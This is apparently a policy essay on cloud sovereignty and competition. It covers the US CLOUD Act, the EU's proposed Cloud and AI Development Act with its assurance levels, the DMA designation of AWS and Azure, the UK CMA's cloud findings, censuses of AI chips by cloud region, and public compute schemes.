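In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't reach abroad, and the case went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider under US jurisdiction that receives a US warrant must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad.

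Under the act, investigators still generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of a customer's files, based on probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The provider can challenge the order. The act has a special procedure for this when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019, but until it has one, a provider with a customer in France can't use the procedure and has to rely on older, vaguer rules about conflicts between national laws. EU data protection law also restricts transferring personal data solely on a foreign court's order, so Amazon could receive an American order that European law forbids it to obey.

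European ownership doesn't fully protect data, because a French provider that does enough business in the United States can fall under American jurisdiction. China also compels its companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

The CLOUD Act covers data disclosure. American intelligence agencies have separate powers to collect foreigners' communications, and sanctions and export law provide the power to cut off a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A closer parallel for AI is the export order of June 2026, after which Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers.

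Customers can limit what a disclosure order reveals by keeping their own encryption keys, because the act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold. This works well for archived data, but a training run requires confidential computing. Encryption doesn't protect customers from an order to shut off the service.

### From certification to a sovereignty law

The EU first tried to address foreign legal orders through its planned cloud certificate, EUCS. France wanted to reserve the highest level for providers immune from non-European law. Its national scheme, SecNumCloud, does this by limiting foreign shareholdings. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected, and American technology associations called the idea discriminatory. A draft of March 2024 dropped the requirement, and European companies such as Airbus and Orange protested.

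In January 2026 the Commission proposed limiting certificates to technical risks. On 3 June it proposed a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to deal with ownership and control. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to the public sector. The last column of the table is an inference from the criteria.

| Level | Main criteria | Could an American provider qualify? |
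| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Probably |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too; an EU cloud certificate; safeguards against foreign access, sanctions and interruption; audits of foreign source code | Perhaps, with a largely independent European subsidiary |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, or in a country the Commission has recognised | Only if the Commission recognised the United States |
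| 4 | Ownership and control in the EU without exception; a certificate at the "high" level; control over the design and maintenance of all software | No |

The level 1 criterion about software flaws would mainly be a problem for Chinese providers, because China has required companies since 2021 to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours. Amazon and Microsoft would find level 2 hard to meet, because an American parent company can't lawfully promise to ignore American sanctions. It would instead have to show that its European operation could carry on without it. Amazon has moved in this direction with its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, which has its own German company and European staff. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products from American companies increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but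 often change the form of the dependence instead of ending it.

At level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country only if, among other conditions, its law can't force providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet this condition after what happened to Anthropic's models in the same month as the proposal.

The proposal would bind public authorities when they buy cloud services, and so indirectly bind their providers. Almost every provider that sells to the public sector would need level 1. Member states and EU institutions would then assess risks in fields such as energy, healthcare, water, policing and defence to decide which activities need a higher level. The Commission would supply a template and could set the level for some activities itself. Large private operators in these fields, such as power companies, could make similar assessments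 of their own providers, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. The start-up in Lyon could still rent from any provider, but if it wanted to sell its model to a ministry as a cloud service, the level required for that service would probably restrict where it could run the model.

A separate rule would give bidders for public contracts credit for using European technology and doing research in Europe. The preamble suggests at most 15 points out of 120 for this, so it would help a European supplier win only in a close contest.

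None of this is law yet. According to *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Inside Global Tech expects the four levels to be one of the main points of dispute. Even if lawmakers agreed quickly, no provider could reach level 2 until the EU finished its cloud certification scheme.

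The best argument for the proposal is that no security audit can protect a ministry from a lawful order to its provider's parent company. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the proposal as an effective restriction on non-EU providers for sensitive work, which is probably justified for a defence ministry. The drawbacks grow as the higher levels spread to ordinary services. Inside Global Tech warns that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until the risk assessments are finished, and that member states may reach different conclusions. If Ireland put hospital records at level 2 and France put them at level 3, a provider could sell the same product to hospitals in Dublin but not in Lyon.

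### A European provider with weaker defences

Supporters of sovereignty rules often present them as security measures, but a provider can pass an ownership test and still have weaker security practices than a foreign-owned one. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two providers. The first is Swedish, has no business outside Europe and would pass any ownership test. Its staff replace signing keys by hand, it uses one key for all customers, and it deletes access logs after thirty days. The second belongs to an American company. It replaces its keys automatically every month, gives each customer a separate key and keeps its logs for a year.

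The hospital is much safer from an American warrant or sanctions order with the Swedish provider, but the American provider is much safer if hackers steal a signing key, because the theft would expose fewer customers for a shorter time and leave a record. The hospital should probably choose the American provider, because criminals attack hospitals regularly and an American prosecutor rarely has any interest in a Swedish patient's records. A foreign ministry preparing for trade talks with Washington might reasonably choose the Swedish provider, though it would do better to pay the company to repair its defences first.

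This doesn't mean American providers are generally more secure. In 2023, hackers read the US commerce secretary's email through an American provider that had made both of the Swedish company's mistakes with its keys. European ownership doesn't prevent accidents either. In March 2021, a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre owned by OVHcloud, the largest French provider, and some customers lost their data permanently.

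The Commission's proposal partly allows for this by requiring a security certificate from level 2 upwards. But Inside Global Tech mentions the "high" certificate only at level 4. If a weaker certificate is enough for level 3, a European provider with moderate security could win a contract from which an American provider with a "high" certificate was excluded. Lawmakers could avoid that by letting the buyer set separate minimums for security and control.

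S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud on software from Google. It would probably pass the ownership test at level 3, but it would fail at level 4 because Google develops the software. If the United States forbade Google to send updates, S3NS could keep its machines running, and its customers would still be out of reach of an American shutdown order. But newly discovered flaws would go unrepaired, so the service would become less secure over time.

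### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

A provider can have power over its customers even without a foreign government behind it. On 8 December 2026 the EU designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated. The companies have six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

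Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a service normally becomes a gatekeeper by meeting numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services did not meet the thresholds. Cloud providers sell mostly to companies under contract, so their individual users are hard to count. The DMA also allows the European Commission to designate a service after investigating its market position, and the Commission opened two such investigations in November 2025. It reached the preliminary view that the companies were the two largest cloud providers in the EU, that they had led the market for nearly two decades, and that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) also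 found that their AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers chose a cloud.

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, identifies two gatekeeper duties that apply fairly directly to cloud providers. A gatekeeper may not hinder users from switching between software and services that they reach through its platform, which could stop a provider from tying its own database or AI tools to its cloud. It must also let users move their data out continuously and in real time. According to Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, designation also limits self-preferencing, the favouring of a company's own products over a rival's. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

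Lawmakers wrote most of the DMA with search engines, app stores and social networks in mind, and Kirkwood notes that few of its other articles suit the cloud. A third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market, is still open.

*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge its gatekeeper designation in court, and that Microsoft complains the Commission ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Google's worldwide share of the cloud market is about 14%, compared with 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. Microsoft's complaint has some merit for AI, because Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. The Commission looked at the whole cloud market, where AI chips are only one product.

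Amazon made its main objections in June, in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. The company says that it faces healthy competition, that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud, and that a second layer of rules could deter investment. The rules do overlap, since the Data Act bans fees for switching providers from January 2027. But GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving an application is a separate part of the problem and remains the hard part.

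This is especially true for AI developers. Providers commonly charge *egress fees* of up to about nine cents a gigabyte for data that leave their cloud. At that price, the start-up would pay $180 to move its two-terabyte model elsewhere. Even moving 500 terabytes of training data at five cents a gigabyte would cost only $25,000, less than a thousandth of its $43 million bill for chips. A developer is more likely to stay with its provider because of a long contract, unused free credits, software written for chips that only one cloud offers, or a lack of spare chips elsewhere. The DMA's rules on data do little about any of these.

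### The British findings

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached similar conclusions earlier but has used milder remedies. It opened the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services, and Google was a distant third. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) summarises three ways in which customers' choice was limited:

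- Egress fees made it expensive to move data to another cloud or to use two clouds together.
- Technical differences made it difficult to run one application across several clouds.
- Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud, so the same software cost more on a rival's machines.

ITPro's *'Misses the mark'* reports that Amazon and Microsoft both disputed the report. The investigators had recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status, which would allow the regulator to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from the companies to drop egress fees for British customers who switch providers, lower them for those who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. *UK Cloud Regulator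 Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the debate about whether this was enough.

The voluntary route was faster than a designation, and the CMA kept the option of returning to formal powers. But this route did little about the third problem, on which the CMA saw no material progress from Microsoft. The CMA therefore began investigating Microsoft's business software in May and proposed in October to give Microsoft strategic market status there. In October it also thought the two companies could do more on the cloud, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it began asking developers how they use cloud access-control systems and Kubernetes, a tool that runs applications across many machines.

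Easier switching would also make customers more resilient. Kirkwood reports that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. An organisation with a working second cloud could have moved its most important services there. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat, which might eventually help customers more than lower fees would.

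### Would more competition weaken oversight?

Plans to regulate AI through cloud providers rely on there being few providers. Competition authorities want customers to have more choice, so the two policies seem to conflict.

The conflict between competition policy and customer checks is small so far. Neither the EU nor Britain is breaking up a provider, and the DMA permits that only after systematic violations. If a government did replace the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, with fifty equal companies, each would own about 1.4% of the world total. The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the world total is at least that large, so each new company would have at least about 87,000. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over ninety days takes about 32,000. All fifty companies could host one, and a developer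 that objected to one provider's checks could try the other 49.

Supervising fifty companies is still feasible, since American bank regulators oversee more than 4,000. The greater difficulties are that smaller providers would be more afraid of losing a customer and that a developer could split its work among more of them. Reports to a single regulator, already desirable, would become essential.

Concentration also harms oversight because regulators hesitate to punish a provider that many agencies, banks or hospitals depend on. If customers could switch easily, a regulator could suspend a careless provider without disrupting these services. Competition would make it easier to enforce security rules against providers, but it would also make it harder to use providers to enforce AI rules.

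Portability rules can conflict directly with an order to stop a dangerous training run. The regulator also needs the cloud provider to freeze the latest checkpoint, but a duty to let customers move their data continuously would help the developer move the checkpoint to another cloud. A law that authorises such orders should state that they override portability rules.

### Where the AI chips are

The number of providers is a secondary concern for most countries, because no provider has AI chips there. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first census of AI chips in public clouds. They listed every *cloud region* (a cluster of connected data centres in one area) that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023. They recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region, using the providers' websites and ordering pages. They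 also interviewed ten experts to check and explain the results.

They found 187 regions in 39 countries or territories, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips.

| Place | Regions with AI chips | With the H100 (2023) | With the A100 (2020) | With the V100 (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| EU | 11 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
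| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| World | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those whose chips are more useful for inference the "Compute South", and those with none "Compute Deserts". Seventeen of the 30 countries had A100s, and the other 13 had only V100s. Outside the United States, customers could rent an H100 only in one region in the Netherlands.

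The census counts cloud regions rather than chips, so a region with 50 H100s counts as much as one with 50,000. Providers keep the number of chips confidential. China's lead in regions therefore doesn't mean that it had more compute. The experts thought that American regions probably had more chips of each type, so the true gap is likely to be wider than the table shows. The census also omits Google's own chips, smaller providers and private clusters. It lists only one region in Malaysia, with V100s, yet the country soon became a major source of Nvidia computing for Chinese developers through data centres that this kind of census wouldn't cover.

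A later census by the same group covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware for training. Part of the increase comes from the three providers the group added. Most countries still had no AI chips in the clouds it examined.

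Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can enforce its rules more easily on machines in its own territory. That would give the Netherlands some power over AI developers even if none were Dutch. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's report of the later census, also considers who owns the data centres and who made the chips. If the start-up in Lyon moved from Amazon to a French provider in Frankfurt, the data centre and its owner would both be European. The chips would still come from Nvidia, and the United States could refuse to license the next shipment, as it can for data centres in other countries. None of the criteria that Inside Global Tech lists for the four assurance levels requires European chips, presumably because there are almost none for providers to buy.

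### Public compute

Governments can also supply compute themselves. A university group renting 500 H100s for a month at $2 per chip-hour would pay $720,000, more than many research grants provide. Public schemes give such groups time on shared machines, usually for free.

| Scheme | Main machines at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | No fleet of its own; time on federal supercomputers, and donated credits and services from companies |
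| EuroHPC and its AI Factories (EU) | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s; Leonardo in Italy, about 13,800 A100s; LUMI in Finland, about 11,900 AMD chips; MareNostrum 5 in Spain, about 4,500 H100s |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Isambard-AI in Bristol, 5,448 GH200s; Dawn in Cambridge, about 1,000 Intel chips |

A GH200 does AI arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The four European machines together provide fewer than 40,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If JUPITER ran nothing else for ninety days at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for the largest models. Isambard-AI could only just cross that threshold. But hundreds of projects share these machines. One of the EU's schemes for companies offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, while the start-up's run would need 21.6 million.

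All three governments plan to expand their computing capacity. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for one of its laboratories. Britain aims to increase the capacity of its scheme twentyfold by 2030. The EU wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would pay part of the cost. If the chips were B200s, five gigafactories would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, roughly two thirds of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

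Public compute won't let a university or start-up keep pace with frontier AI developers. It is better used for work that companies neglect or shouldn't do alone, such as independent tests of their models. It also gives a government direct control over access, since the government can identify every user and set conditions before granting computing time. However, governments buy hardware slowly, and it soon becomes outdated. The Leonardo supercomputer opened in 2022, and Nvidia has since released two newer generations of chips. A committee also has to choose the projects, and it may prefer established professors to unknown companies. When chips are scarce, a government that buys 100,000 of them leaves fewer for private customers.

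### The European shortage

European developers face a shortage of computing capacity that grants of computer time can't fix. The Commission says the EU has too few data centres for its AI ambitions. By its figures, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% in 2022. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Each member state would have to name at least one "acceleration zone", where builders would get permits within twelve months.

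Faster permits are probably the most useful part of the law for a developer like the start-up in Lyon, because they increase supply regardless of who owns the data centres. American companies are best able to use them, so the same law would help Amazon build in Europe while excluding it from some of the public contracts that might use the new capacity. Amazon's warning about investment deserves some weight. Hyperscalers are unlikely to abandon a market as large as the EU, but while chips are scarce they can choose where to install the next 10,000, and a country with simpler rules may get them first.

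A data centre in France does not guarantee compute for French developers, because its owner may rent the whole site to OpenAI or Anthropic for ten years. A government that offers fast permits, land or a grid connection could ask the operator in return to reserve a share of its chips for smaller customers at the market price. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a tenth would be enough for the start-up's run.
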